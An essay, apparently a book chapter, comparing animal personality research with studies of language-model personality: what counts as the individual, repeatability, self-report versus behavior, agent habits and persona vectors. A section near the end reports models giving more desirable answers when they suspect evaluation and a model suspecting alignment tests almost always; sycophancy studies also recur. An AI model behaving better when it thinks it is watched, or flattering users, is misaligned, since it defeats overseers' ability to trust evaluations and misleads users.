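When Briffa and Greenaway returned to the shore to startle their anemones again, each animal was still on its rock. An anemone has one body and one history, so it was clear what to measure the second time. This is less clear if a researcher measures a chatbot's courtesy on Monday and again on Friday. By Friday the company may have rewritten the chatbot's instructions, different computers will probably produce the replies, and Monday's conversation is over. Whether the researcher has measured the same individual twice depends on what counts as the individual.

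In a language model, the individual could be the weights, the weights plus a set of instructions, a single conversation, or a persona. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey most of these candidates for the related question of where a language model's mind would be if it had one.

### Weights and instructions

Most personality tests of language models treat the weights as the individual. Meyer and colleagues, for example, counted each of their 56 models as one respondent. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this view for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarize. Weights are abstract and may never be run. They don't change during a conversation, whereas a running copy of the model does. And the same weights behave so differently in different contexts that no single description of their character fits.

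Only the last reason is a serious problem for attributing traits to the weights. Something that doesn't change can still have a lasting tendency, and every running copy of the weights could share that tendency. But if the same weights can produce both a patient tutor and a sneering villain, it is hard to say whether the weights are patient.

The computers that run the model are no more consistent than the weights are, though they may be the nearest thing to a body. Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that clusters of chips often interweave the computations for many different chats, so one chip can be helping to write a sermon, a tax letter and a love poem at the same moment. One conversation can also move between data centers.

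Companies usually run a model with a system prompt, standing instructions that may give it a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. Users of a companion app therefore interact with the weights and the instructions together. The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman come close to treating this combination as the individual. They predict a running model's behavior, according to Beckmann and Butlin, from the helpful, honest and harmless aims that post-training encourages, plus any goals that the prompt adds.

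With people, we would count such instructions as part of the situation. If a shop assistant is cheerful only because the manager insists on it, the manager's rules aren't part of the assistant's personality. The comparison is imperfect because we could also observe the shop assistant outside work, while the companion app's character may exist only where its instructions apply.

### The persistent interlocutor illusion

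In his 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness, Jonathan Birch describes the persistent interlocutor illusion, the impression that a single companion listens and replies throughout a conversation with a chatbot. Each step in the conversation is a separate processing event, and successive steps may take place in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Many models also contain separately trained sub-networks, and different steps may use different ones. Birch thinks only the written record connects the steps, which is too little to make them the work of one lasting individual.

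A common reply is that something can be real and lasting without staying on one machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives the example of an online shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world but still keeps your purchases until you pay. Chalmers similarly argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. On this view, the individual survives even if the company switches to a different model halfway through.

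Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how models process text. As a model reads or writes each token (a word or part of one), it stores internal results, which can include plans, and it can use them at later tokens. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude started the new line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The word "rabbit" was not in the transcript at that point, so something more than the transcript connected the steps.

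When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds these internal results by reprocessing the transcript. If it runs the same model, it gets nearly identical results. A different model would produce its own results and might plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that changing models mid-conversation probably brings in a new mind, whereas Chalmers would count one individual throughout.

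Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch about where to look for the individual. They argue that a character emerges from the exchange between the user and the model as each tries to anticipate the other. They call this character a real pattern, meaning that we can predict the conversation much more efficiently by attributing beliefs and desires to the character than by tracking the computations. Several models can sustain one such pattern. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in *Cast Away*, since nobody needs to attribute a mind to the ball to predict what it will do.

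They assume for the sake of argument that being usefully predictable in this way is enough for having a mind, and their conclusion depends on that assumption. If the user helps to make the character, some of the character's warmth may be the user's doing, and personality researchers would be wrong to credit all of it to the model.

The dispute about the illusion matters less for traits than it first appears. If Birch is right and nothing persists through a conversation, the servers in Vancouver and Virginia may still run the same weights, which could produce the same tendencies in both places. If Chalmers is right and each conversation has its own individual, a chatbot that is courteous in a thousand conversations is a thousand courteous individuals, and we still need to explain why they are alike. The likely explanation is the weights and instructions they share.

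### Personas as individuals

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that users are talking to the Assistant persona. If so, perhaps the persona is the individual. Beckmann and Butlin develop this idea in two ways. On the instance-persona view, an individual is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, an individual is the machinery in a model that produces that persona, so the same individual can appear in many conversations.

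In some long conversations, a model drifts from the Assistant into a character that claims to be conscious, and researchers can track this drift in the model's internal activity. If the conversation is the individual, its personality has changed, but if the persona is the individual, a different one has replaced it.

Beckmann and Butlin compare a model's change of persona with the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his skull. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think he survived with a different personality. Gage also kept his memories, just as a new persona can draw on everything the model processed under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this comparison counts against the instance-persona view, though they don't think it settles the matter.

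Personas have the advantage of being more consistent than conversations or weights, but this is partly true by definition, because Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognizable profile of dispositions. If the Assistant became cruel, we would say that a different persona had taken over, so we could never discover that the Assistant persona itself had changed. A hyena that became calm would still be the same hyena. Animal researchers can discover that an animal's personality is unstable, which makes a finding of stability more informative.

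Beckmann and Butlin mention the objection that personas are more like personalities than like individuals, and they call it coherent but say we don't have to accept it. For research on traits, the objection seems right to me. We want to know whether an individual has a lasting personality, and we can't find that out if we treat the personality itself as the individual.

### Repeatability depends on the choice

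Repeatability puts a number on these disagreements. It divides the variance between individuals by the total variance:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

In *The repeatability of behaviour*, Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) collected 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species. The average was 0.37, the figure Weiss and colleagues cite. Aggression and habitat choice were among the most repeatable behaviors, and migration and mate preference were among the least. The researchers included only studies of individual animals, not of pairs, groups or colonies.

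Suppose we test several models under several persona instructions, such as "you are a gentle tutor" and "you are a blunt critic", and score many replies for courtesy. I use invented variances and assume that they add up: differences between weights contribute 1, differences between instructions contribute 6, and differences between samples (replies from the same weights under the same instructions) contribute 1.

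| What counts as the individual | Variance between individuals | Variance within individuals | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 0.125 |
| The persona instructions, whatever the weights | 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.75 |
| The weights plus the instructions | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 | 0.875 |

How repeatable courtesy is, measured from the same replies, depends on what counts as the individual. If the weights alone are the individual, courtesy is much less repeatable than average animal behavior, because a change of instructions makes one individual behave inconsistently. Courtesy becomes slightly more repeatable than the anemones' startle response if the instructions are part of the individual, since changing them then replaces one individual with another.

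We can't decide what counts as an individual by choosing the definition that gives the highest repeatability. Dividing individuals more finely raises repeatability because it moves variance from within individuals to between them. An anemone researcher could raise it by counting each animal as one individual when hungry and another when fed, but nobody would accept that as evidence of personality.

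The result for the weights also depends on which instructions the researchers try. If the variations were mild and contributed a variance of 0.5 instead of 6, the repeatability of the weights would rise to 1 / 2.5, or 0.4, close to the animal average. But large effects are realistic, since Serapio-García and colleagues raised and lowered most models' trait scores by describing a different character in the prompt.

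*Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* reports a survey of 430 animal researchers, who differed over how to interpret repeatability and how to define animal personality. But animal researchers seldom have to argue about which animal they measured. Model researchers have the advantage of being able to separate an individual from its situation. Anyone can give every model every set of instructions, whereas Briffa and Greenaway couldn't easily move each anemone to every other anemone's spot.

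### Quirks that differ between models

Models are easy to tell apart by their writing. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, cite a program that identified with 97% accuracy which model had written a text, even after paraphrasing. But the program relied mainly on surface habits, such as favorite phrases and formatting. Kriegmair and Wulff wanted to know whether models also differ in how they judge particular things.

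They asked 10 models with publicly available weights to rate words on 14 scales, including how concrete a word is, how funny, how exciting, how closely connected with morality, and how masculine or feminine. Each model rated 107,083 words five times on every scale, which gave about 74.9 million usable ratings in total. For each scale, Kriegmair and Wulff then split every rating into five parts:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

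Here y_ijk is the rating that model j gave word i on its kth attempt, and μ is the overall average. Trait, τ_i, is how far the models as a group rate that word above or below the average. Bias, β_j, is a model's tendency to rate every word high or low. Idiosyncrasy, ι_ij, is how far a model departs from the others on a particular word after the analysis removes its bias. The last term, ε_ijk, is the variation between repeated attempts.

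In an invented example, models rate "bicycle" on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). The overall average is 4, and the models as a group rate "bicycle" 0.5 higher. One model rates everything 0.3 lower than the others, so we would expect it to give "bicycle" about 4.2. If its ratings of the word average 5.2, its idiosyncrasy for "bicycle" is 1. A single rating of 5 has a residual of −0.2.

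The name "Trait" is misleading here because it refers to agreement between models about words, which has nothing to do with a model's personality. If every model had given identical ratings, Trait would account for all the variance. In the actual data, it accounted for 32.1% on average.

Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any idiosyncrasy, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to it, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Roughly half of the variance in the real data was general bias or variation between attempts.

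They also tested whether a model's quirks on 13 scales could predict its quirks on the remaining scale, then tried the same prediction using other models' quirks. For every model, its own quirks explained, on average, between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variation as another model's did. With the raw ratings, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49. These ratios don't measure how accurate the predictions were, but they do show that the quirks form a pattern particular to each model.

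Repeatability usually measures a different kind of individuality from this. If we averaged over all the words, only bias would count as a difference between models, and idiosyncrasy would count as variation within them. Bell and colleagues note that repeatability falls when individuals respond differently to changes in their environment. Kriegmair and Wulff follow a tradition in human psychology of looking for individuality in those different responses. This fits Adolphs and Xu's idea that a personality shows in how behavior varies with context.

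The quirks are also harder to explain as copying than most questionnaire evidence is. If models had learned only what people generally think about words, their ratings would tend to agree, and the Trait term would capture that agreement. Idiosyncrasy is what remains after the analysis removes it. The models' ratings matched published human ratings only moderately, with average correlations between 0.48 and 0.67.

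However, the models could still be copying from different text. Developers use different mixtures of training text, and Microsoft trained one of the ten models, phi-4, with a curriculum of artificial text. A model might associate bicycles with masculinity because its training text contained more cycling magazines aimed at men. A quirk could also be a stable mistake about an unusual word. The results are therefore evidence against the models copying a shared human consensus, but they don't rule out copying altogether.

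Even a real quirk in how a model rates "bicycle" is much narrower than a temperament. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks predict how models behave in other tasks, and whether they would persist if the words appeared in context. The study used one fixed prompt for each kind of rating and didn't vary the persona. In my invented example, holding the instructions constant would remove their variance of 6 and raise the repeatability of the weights from 0.125 to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. A study with this design can find differences between weights, but it can't show whether those differences persist when the persona changes.

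### Changes of prompt, role and time

Studies that do vary the wording or the role generally find that models are less stable than people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* found that when models took the same personality scales repeatedly, their scores varied significantly more than people's. The models also answered inconsistently when the items were reworded. When they played a role, the traits they showed depended significantly on the model's parameters, so the role didn't completely determine those traits.

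Models' moral judgments also vary with the prompt. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, models have adjusted their moral reasoning to suit a political identity mentioned in the prompt. Their scores on a test of moral reasoning also fell considerably when researchers changed the language or the prompt. These findings come from studies from 2023 and 2024, so they may exaggerate how unstable current models are.

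Stability over time means something different for a model. Bell and colleagues found that animal behavior was more repeatable when measurements were taken within a year of each other, at least with two unusually large studies excluded. One likely reason is that over a longer interval an animal may mature, go hungry or change rank, so staying bold throughout is a harder test of consistency. Weights don't age, so repeating a question to the same weights a month later, with the same prompt and settings, is no harder a test than repeating it a minute later. The closest equivalent for a model would be to test it before and after further training or a long stretch of varied work.

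AI agents that keep a name, a memory and relationships over many sessions come closer to having a history. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) began with such an agent, which had lost its assigned identity. Its conversation history was intact, but the software had stopped supplying the persona instructions when the agent resumed work. In later tests, agents kept their identity in every context as long as those instructions were present. Without them, the conversation history could sustain the persona for a while, but a single automated "heartbeat" turn could make the agent revert towards the default assistant.

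This result supports counting the instructions as part of whatever stays consistent, since a record of past behavior was not enough to preserve the identity. The change can also be hard to see, because some agents went back to chatting apparently normally while still identifying themselves as the default assistant. A researcher who scored only their manner could have recorded one consistent individual, even though the agent no longer identified itself as the character the researcher meant to measure.

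## Whether trait scores predict behavior

The last step in inferring a disposition is to test whether it predicts new behavior, as Weiss and colleagues did with the chimpanzees at Gombe. Researchers have run similar tests on language models. The predictions are mostly poor when the trait scores come from a model's own questionnaire answers, and considerably better when observers infer the scores from what the model does.

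### Checking animal ratings against behavior

The standards for these tests come from a dispute about people. In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality scores only weakly predict what someone will do in a particular situation, and defenders of traits had to show what the scores were useful for. *Are we barking up the right tree?*, by Samuel Gosling and Simine Vazire, applies criteria from that dispute to animals. Independent observers must agree about an animal's traits. Their ratings must predict its behavior or what happens to it in life, and must not merely reflect the observers' theories about which traits go together. Gosling and Vazire judged in 2002 that research on animals had met all these criteria.

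A year later, Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John compared personality ratings of pet dogs with those of the dogs' owners. Owners rated themselves and their dogs on comparable traits, such as extraversion in people and energy in dogs, and someone who knew them both also rated them. Strangers then watched the dogs in a series of tests at a dog park and rated them only on what they saw. The ratings of dogs were about as accurate as the ratings of people. Owners and acquaintances tended to agree about a dog, and the owners' ratings tended to match the strangers' ratings.

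The strangers had no history with the dogs, so they couldn't have been remembering the same events as the owners, which was a possible problem at Gombe. Shared language can't explain the match either, because although it might lead everyone to assume that energetic dogs are also friendly, a stranger couldn't learn from it which dog is energetic.

### Questionnaire answers and behavior in models

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models' questionnaire scores pass the same kind of check. They first gave six small base models and their post-trained versions a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is).

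Post-training led the models to describe themselves more favorably, with higher scores on openness and agreeableness and lower scores on neuroticism. Their scores also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. The correlations between traits became more like those in people. For example, higher neuroticism went with lower self-regulation, which the base models didn't reliably show.

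The researchers then gave behavioral tasks to twelve post-trained models, including larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- **Risk-taking:** The model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earned points and bad cards lost them.
- **Social bias:** The model matched names associated with different social groups to words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** The model answered factual questions, half of them altered to include invented things, and stated how confident it was. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared it with the confidence it gave on reviewing the answer.
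- **Sycophancy:** The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophancy.

Research on people suggests how traits should relate to many of these behaviors. Extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so the scores may have some relation to behavior. But nearly half of the significant associations ran in the opposite direction, so the scores are not useful for predicting what a model will do.

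Some larger models did better. Of all the associations, significant or not, 64% matched the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance, and one such result among twelve models could be luck. All twelve models are now old, and the six small ones were far from the best available even in 2025.

Han and colleagues also tried to change behavior by assigning a persona. Prompts describing an agreeable character greatly increased the models' agreeableness scores on the questionnaire. The researchers tested how well each score predicted whether a model had received the persona. With one version of the prompt, the coefficient was 3.95 for agreeableness (p < 0.001) but only 0.03 for sycophancy in the moral dilemmas (p = 0.67). A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores but not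 the number of cards that models turned over.

### Whether the test was fair

Han and colleagues' main analysis has a weakness that makes the failure less surprising. It compares runs of the same model under different prompts and temperatures, so it tests whether a model takes more risks under the settings where it describes itself as more extraverted. If post-training has made the self-description nearly constant, there is little variation left to predict behavior. An owner who rated the same dog 27 times would also give slightly different answers, and nobody would expect those differences to track how lively the dog was each time.

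The Big Five may also be the wrong instrument. Even in people, broad traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up largely by the same team. The researchers also asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward the exact behavior in each task. For example, they would ask whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

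The researchers put the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation between the most relevant answers and the behavior.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people. The Big Five still predicted almost nothing on those tasks, with no average correlation above 0.07. So part of the earlier failure came from asking about broad traits.

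The sycophancy results show why a correlation within one conversation can mislead. Models described their intentions fairly similarly in both arrangements (0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). Having the questionnaire in the conversation evidently changed what the models did next. A model that has just written that it intends to resist pressure has, in effect, given itself an instruction, so its behavior can match its answer without a lasting tendency that produces both.

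Implicit bias showed the opposite pattern. The behavior was almost identical in both arrangements (0.98), so it had a stable source outside the conversation. But stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. A model can evidently have a lasting disposition that is the opposite of what its self-description suggests.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between trait scores and behavior when the conversations were separate. Qwen3 235B, the exception in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14, so its earlier success looks less like the start of a trend.

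### Self-reports from newer models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided both problems by comparing different models and writing new questions for them. The 300 items covered chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards.

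Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of AI models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Human and AI ratings of the same models correlated at 0.51 on average, so observers could see real differences. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with so few models even that figure is very uncertain.

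The failure on guardedness is the most telling, because human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded. Borrowed human vocabulary can't fully explain the gap, since these questions were about what chatbots do.

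Two other studies from 2026 found similar gaps between trait scores and behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, all 25 models' self-ratings fell in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most of the models favored the impulsive option in scenarios that the researchers built from the same kinds of statements.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 11 tasks, chosen because people's choices in them correlated with the matching part of a personality inventory. The gap between self-reports and choices, measured as the mean squared difference between the two scores, was 0.445 for people, 0.234 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3. A small gap isn't always a good sign, though. One tiny model had a gap of only 0.189 because it stayed near the middle of the scale on everything, as an animal with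 no distinctive traits might.

### Cases where an assigned trait changed behavior

An assigned trait can affect more than questionnaire answers. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which readers could often recognize the intended persona from a model's writing. In their own tests, assigning an agreeable persona also had a significant effect on sycophancy with at least one of three prompt wordings, although this effect was much smaller than the effect on self-reports.

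Training may link a trait to behavior better than prompting does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The agreeable persona mostly failed to produce this link between warmth and agreement. Training on one narrow behavior can also affect others, which suggests that some of a model's behaviors share a cause.

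Yang and colleagues had models write down their assigned traits, which of those traits the situation involved, and how to act consistently with them before making a choice. Of the 13 models tested with and without this step, 12 made choices closer to their assigned personality with it. The models therefore had enough information to connect a trait with a choice, but often didn't use it unless the prompt required them to. An anxious person doesn't usually have to recall being anxious before avoiding a stranger, so the models' behavior looks more like following a character description than having the trait.

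Prompts can also name a behavior directly. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) told two Gemma 4 models to adopt the behavior they showed least often on each of 23 measures. In the larger model, the average frequency rose from 3.6% to 23.0%, but the effect varied widely by behavior. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, while citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%.

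Training the smaller Gemma model on records of Claude Opus 5 at work also barely changed its habits. Its similarity to Opus, on a scale where 1 means identical profiles, was about 0.60 before training and stayed about the same after training with either of two methods.

Resistance to change can be evidence for a disposition. A timid dog doesn't become bold on request, and a tendency that disappeared with every new instruction would hardly count as a disposition. When a persona changes a model's self-description but not its sycophancy, the sycophancy may have a more stable source than the self-description. The model may also be unable to do what the prompt asks, which may be why some of Gemma's habits barely changed.

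### Traits inferred from conduct

In studies of hyenas and dogs, observers supply the trait scores. Han and colleagues tested a method borrowed from research on people, in which the subject supplies the score. The method's failure is good evidence that models' self-descriptions are unreliable, but it doesn't rule out traits that observers infer from a model's behavior. The closest equivalent to the dog study is the part of Contreras's experiment in which people and AI judges rated the same behavior, and the ratings agreed reasonably well.

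Models that work as agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as web search, and leave detailed records of their actions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 of these records for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* and analyzed a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Another AI model labeled each of the agent's steps, for example as planning or analyzing a result, and a word-counting program measured the agent's writing style.

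This produced 318 measures of behavior. After statistically removing the average effects of the task and the harness, the researchers kept a measure only if it passed three tests:

1. A model had to behave similarly in different runs of the same kind of task. This left 179 measures.
2. Differences between models had to carry over from one kind of task to another. This left 118.
3. At least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models. This left 79.

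The last test measures repeatability, and the threshold is well below the animal average of 0.37. However, the figure for models applies to single runs, and averaging many runs gives a more stable estimate for each model.

Factor analysis grouped the 79 measures into six factors. Two concern what agents do. *Planful* models keep stating what they will do next, and *deliberate* models spend more of each step analyzing what they have just seen. The other four concern how agents write, and Zhao and colleagues named them *talkative*, *responsible*, *energetic* and *absolutist*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was among the least.

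These factors were almost unrelated to the models' Big Five scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Energetic writing correlated at only 0.07 with extraversion, though the two should have matched. Zhao and colleagues put the usual correlation between matched traits and behaviors in people at around 0.30. This comparison uses agents' records on many kinds of task, so the artificial dilemmas and card games of earlier studies can't explain the mismatch.

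The factor names need the same caution as "boldness" in hermit crabs. A model scores high on "responsible" if it often writes words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". Newer models score much lower on it (the correlation with release date is −0.68), which mainly means that they write in a less companionable way. The planful factor also results partly from how the measures are defined. An agent that plans at nearly every step will have many steps where planning follows some other activity, so the measures of how often it plans and how often planning follows another activity are bound to correlate.

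More planful models completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.38, and the definition of planfulness doesn't guarantee that link. But newer models are also more planful, and they may succeed more often for other reasons. The study is therefore better evidence that models differ stably in their working habits than that planfulness causes success.

Song and colleagues studied everyday requests that a model can reasonably handle in several ways. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. The researchers had 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, do 86 such tasks three times each, with another AI model playing the user. A judge that couldn't see which model it was reading then classified each record on the 23 measures.

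The models' habits were recognizable across different sets of tasks. Song and colleagues built a profile of a model from half of the tasks, then looked for the most similar profile among those built from the other half. The closest match was the same model about 90% of the time, and it always came from the same model family. Profiles built from only a tenth of the tasks still identified the right model about 80% of the time. Because the two sets shared no tasks, this result comes close to the final step of the inference.

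When the researchers asked 14 of the models how they usually behaved, the answers matched their most common behavior on 51% of the measures, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. These models have some accurate information about their habits, but watching them work is much more reliable.

AI models did most of the observing in both studies, and they may share biases that people don't have. Contreras found that self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. In Song and colleagues' study, however, the AI judge agreed with the human majority in about 84% of cases. Shared bias also couldn't easily make a model recognizable across tasks when the judge didn't know which model it was reading.

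These results strongly support attributing personality to models in the behavioral sense, at least if the individual is the model under ordinary working instructions. They give less support for broad traits. Knowing how a model behaved on one of Song and colleagues' measures reduced the uncertainty about another by only 3.4% on average. About a fifth of the pairs had at least a medium association, so the habits aren't entirely separate. But a broad trait such as conscientiousness should connect many of them, so a model that states its assumptions should also tend to check its work and cite its sources. So far, a model's personality looks more like a collection of stable habits than a few dispositions that explain them.

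### Models that recognize a test

An animal that isn't used to people may hide or freeze when watched, but a hyena doesn't know that someone is scoring its agreeableness or which score people would prefer. A language model is trained on a lot of writing about tests, including personality tests, and can sometimes infer both.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which models from several families gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questions once they could infer that they were being evaluated. The problem also affects conduct. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a recent model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

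A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, although recognition doesn't always change behavior. If considerate and inconsiderate models both acted considerately whenever they suspected a test, considerate behavior in tests would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. As with the nervous-sounding replies, repetition would add little, since a consistent record might show only that the model consistently recognizes tests.

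How much it matters that a model recognizes a test depends on the trait. Knowing that a physics problem is a test doesn't help anyone solve it, but knowing that someone is testing your honesty gives you a reason to be honest. Most of the records Zhao and colleagues used came from benchmarks, so the models may well have recognized them as tests of ability. But the scores depended on completing the task, and a model had little to gain by writing "please" more often. Like the field notes at Gombe, the records were collected for another purpose. Tests of sycophancy, honesty and considerateness are much more exposed to this problem, because the behavior researchers want to measure is also the behavior that earns a good score.

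## Trait representations inside the model

A model may reply differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so researchers want evidence of its traits beyond its replies. Brain studies of anxious monkeys provided such evidence. They supported two separate conclusions, that something lasting in the monkey produces its timid behavior and that a similar mechanism produces timidity in people.

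Researchers can now look for traits inside language models. This is easier than neuroscience in one respect, because they can record every number a model computes, change some of them and run the model again. Their results support the first conclusion fairly well for a few traits, but support the second much less.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its results to them. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, but the activations change with the text, much as a brain's activity changes faster than its wiring.

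A list of numbers can also describe a direction in space, with one dimension for each number. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but this invented example uses two. Suppose a model's activations average (3, 1) when it writes polite replies and (1, 2) when it writes rude ones. Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives (2, −1), the direction from rude to polite. To measure how far an activation lies along this direction, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The polite average scores 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and the rude average scores 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

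Researchers can use such a direction to monitor a model, since a high score suggests that the model is about to reply politely. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it writes. If adding the direction makes the replies politer and subtracting it makes them ruder, the direction helps to cause politeness. Panksepp reasoned the same way when electrical stimulation of an animal's brain made it attack or try to flee.

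### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to extract one:

1. Write two opposite instructions, such as one to act as an evil character and one to act as a harmless character.
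2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions.
3. Have another AI model score the answers for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fall short.
4. Average the activations over the remaining answers, separately for each instruction.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

If h̄ stands for an average activation, the persona vector v is

v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

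To steer the model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replace each activation h at one layer with

h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. μ is the typical size of the model's activations at that layer, so a strength of c = 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth the size of a typical activation. The researchers then ask the steered model new, neutral questions and check whether the trait appears in its answers.

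The method works for many kinds of trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied it to traits including empathy, funniness and formality in a small Llama model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits and steered with each one at five strengths to see how the effect changed with strength. According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the conversation and further training all shift a model's activations along the same persona vectors when they bring out a trait. Prompting and training may therefore change behavior partly through the same mechanism.

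Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these directions form, using 17 saved copies of an open model, OLMo-3 7B, from different points in its initial training on text. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of this training. The directions may have formed earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherently. Some personas developed much later than others. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humor barely worked by the end of this training.

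Vectors from early in training could also steer the finished assistant, although the directions had changed so much that the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Post-training mostly made the personas stronger or weaker. Training on example answers reduced only impoliteness, while later training that favored preferred answers over rejected ones reduced evil and sycophancy.

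The trait directions in an assistant therefore exist before the model is trained as an assistant. A base model has to predict what the villain in a crime novel will do next, and a direction for evil presumably helps. At that stage the direction represents characters in text, since the model has no fixed character of its own. Yet a direction that researchers found using a story about a character named Alex can later change what the assistant says in its own voice.

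Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters felt each of 171 emotions, such as "happy" and "brooding". They then fed the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each emotion. They report that the model's representations of the Assistant's emotional reactions affect its behavior, and compare this to the way an actor's beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. They call these states "functional emotions", a term that leaves open whether the model feels anything.

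### The Assistant among other characters

If a model represents many characters, the Assistant should have a place among them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that place in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 replies. They then averaged the model's activations over the replies that fitted the role, and separately over replies it gave as itself.

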